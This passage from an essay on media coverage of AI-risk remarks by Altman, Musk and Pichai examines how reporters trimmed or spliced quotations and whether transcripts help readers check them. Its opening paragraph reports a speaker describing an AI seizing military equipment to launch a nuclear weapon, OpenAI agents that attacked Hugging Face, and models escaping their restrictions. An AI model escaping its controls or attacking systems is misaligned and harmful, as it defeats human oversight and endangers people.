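He went on to say that the risks would grow along with the models unless companies took more precautions. Asked how AI could threaten humanity, he gave the example of a system taking control of military equipment and ordering the launch of a nuclear weapon. He brought up the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and argued that a sufficiently advanced model could escape its restrictions. He proposed that the leading AI companies test each other's models before releasing them, and thought China might agree to take part.

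A fair account would include both remarks, because the joke alone would make him look as if he didn't care and the proposal alone would make him look more solemn than he was. The proposal is more concrete than the "regulatory oversight" he mentioned at MIT, although it would have competitors do the checking instead of a government.

### What was different from 2014 and 2015

Writers distorted the two older remarks mostly by trimming them. They cut Musk's request for oversight or Altman's mention of safety funding, and some gave Altman a job he didn't have yet. Writers still trim quotations, as they did with "a little terrifying", but the worst errors in 2025 came from joining separate remarks. A 90-minute podcast contains dozens of quotable lines, and a reporter writing about next month's product can nearly always find three or four that seem to fit. Weinberger's list of Altman's thoughts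 had less context than any of these transcripts, but he labeled each quotation separately, so readers could tell that the line about coal plants wasn't about AI.

Pichai's remark was distorted in a third way. Windows Central's headline kept both the danger and the hope in his answer but applied "pretty high" to the wrong quantity. Checking whether both parts were kept, which works fairly well for Altman's 2015 line, would have missed this error.

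The StrictlyVC interview also bears somewhat on the 2015 line. Loizos reminded Altman that when they had talked three years earlier, everyone thought he was being hyperbolic, but he was "dead serious". She recalled him saying that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn its investors a return. The audience laughed. Altman admitted that it sounded like an episode of *Silicon Valley*, a television comedy about the technology business, but added that it was "actually what I believe". This doesn't prove that he meant what he said about the end of the world, but it does show that he sometimes means things that sound like jokes. Laughter on a recording from Airbnb therefore wouldn't do much to settle whether he was joking.

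### Do searchable recordings help?

Transcripts make the context of later remarks easier to find. Readers can't tell from Weinberger's article what Curtis asked Altman in 2015, but they can find Fridman's question to Pichai in about a minute because the podcast's transcript has a timestamped chapter called "P(doom)". Ordinary readers can now also produce transcripts quickly. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a forum post with the relevant parts of the StrictlyVC conversation, appeared two days after the video.

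Searching a transcript can also expose a bad quotation. iGotOffer's version of Pichai's sentence isn't in the Pichai transcript, which is a reason to be suspicious. Searching doesn't help with the Von interview, because the phrase "adults in the room" does appear there. The reader has to go through several paragraphs about childhood and conspiracy theories to discover that Altman wasn't talking about regulation.

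The recordings do not seem to have made reporters more careful. Windows Central embedded the whole Von episode in its article but still misidentified what Altman was referring to. It also took Pichai's quotation from Axios, though Fridman's podcast publishes its own transcript. Video is slow to check, and machine transcripts contain errors. The StrictlyVC transcript repeatedly has "ChachiPT" for ChatGPT, which is harmless, but a missing "not" would be harder to spot.

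Some later coverage has kept the context. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* covers a later podcast on which Altman described people losing control of their future to AI. The headline is frightening, but the line beneath it says he is optimistic, and the article quotes him as thinking that the world "will most likely keep getting much better".

Readers can interpret a remark differently even when the full transcript is available. One commenter on the StrictlyVC forum post quoted Altman's "lights out" sentence, marked a cut, and continued with his words about accidental misuse. The cut removed his statement that misuse was his *short-term* worry, so the comment connected the two much as PC Gamer's headline had, even though the full answer appeared higher on the same page.

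Other commenters were annoyed by Altman's dig at traditional safety thinkers, which the headlines had left out. One accused him of "inventing a guy to be mad at", since hardly anyone in the field thinks that an AI will wake up evil. Another found the dig dismissive and said it would be worrying if that attitude became part of OpenAI's culture. Someone who saw only the headlines could easily have thought Altman too frightened of AI, but these commenters had most of his remarks in front of them and worried that he wasn't frightened enough.
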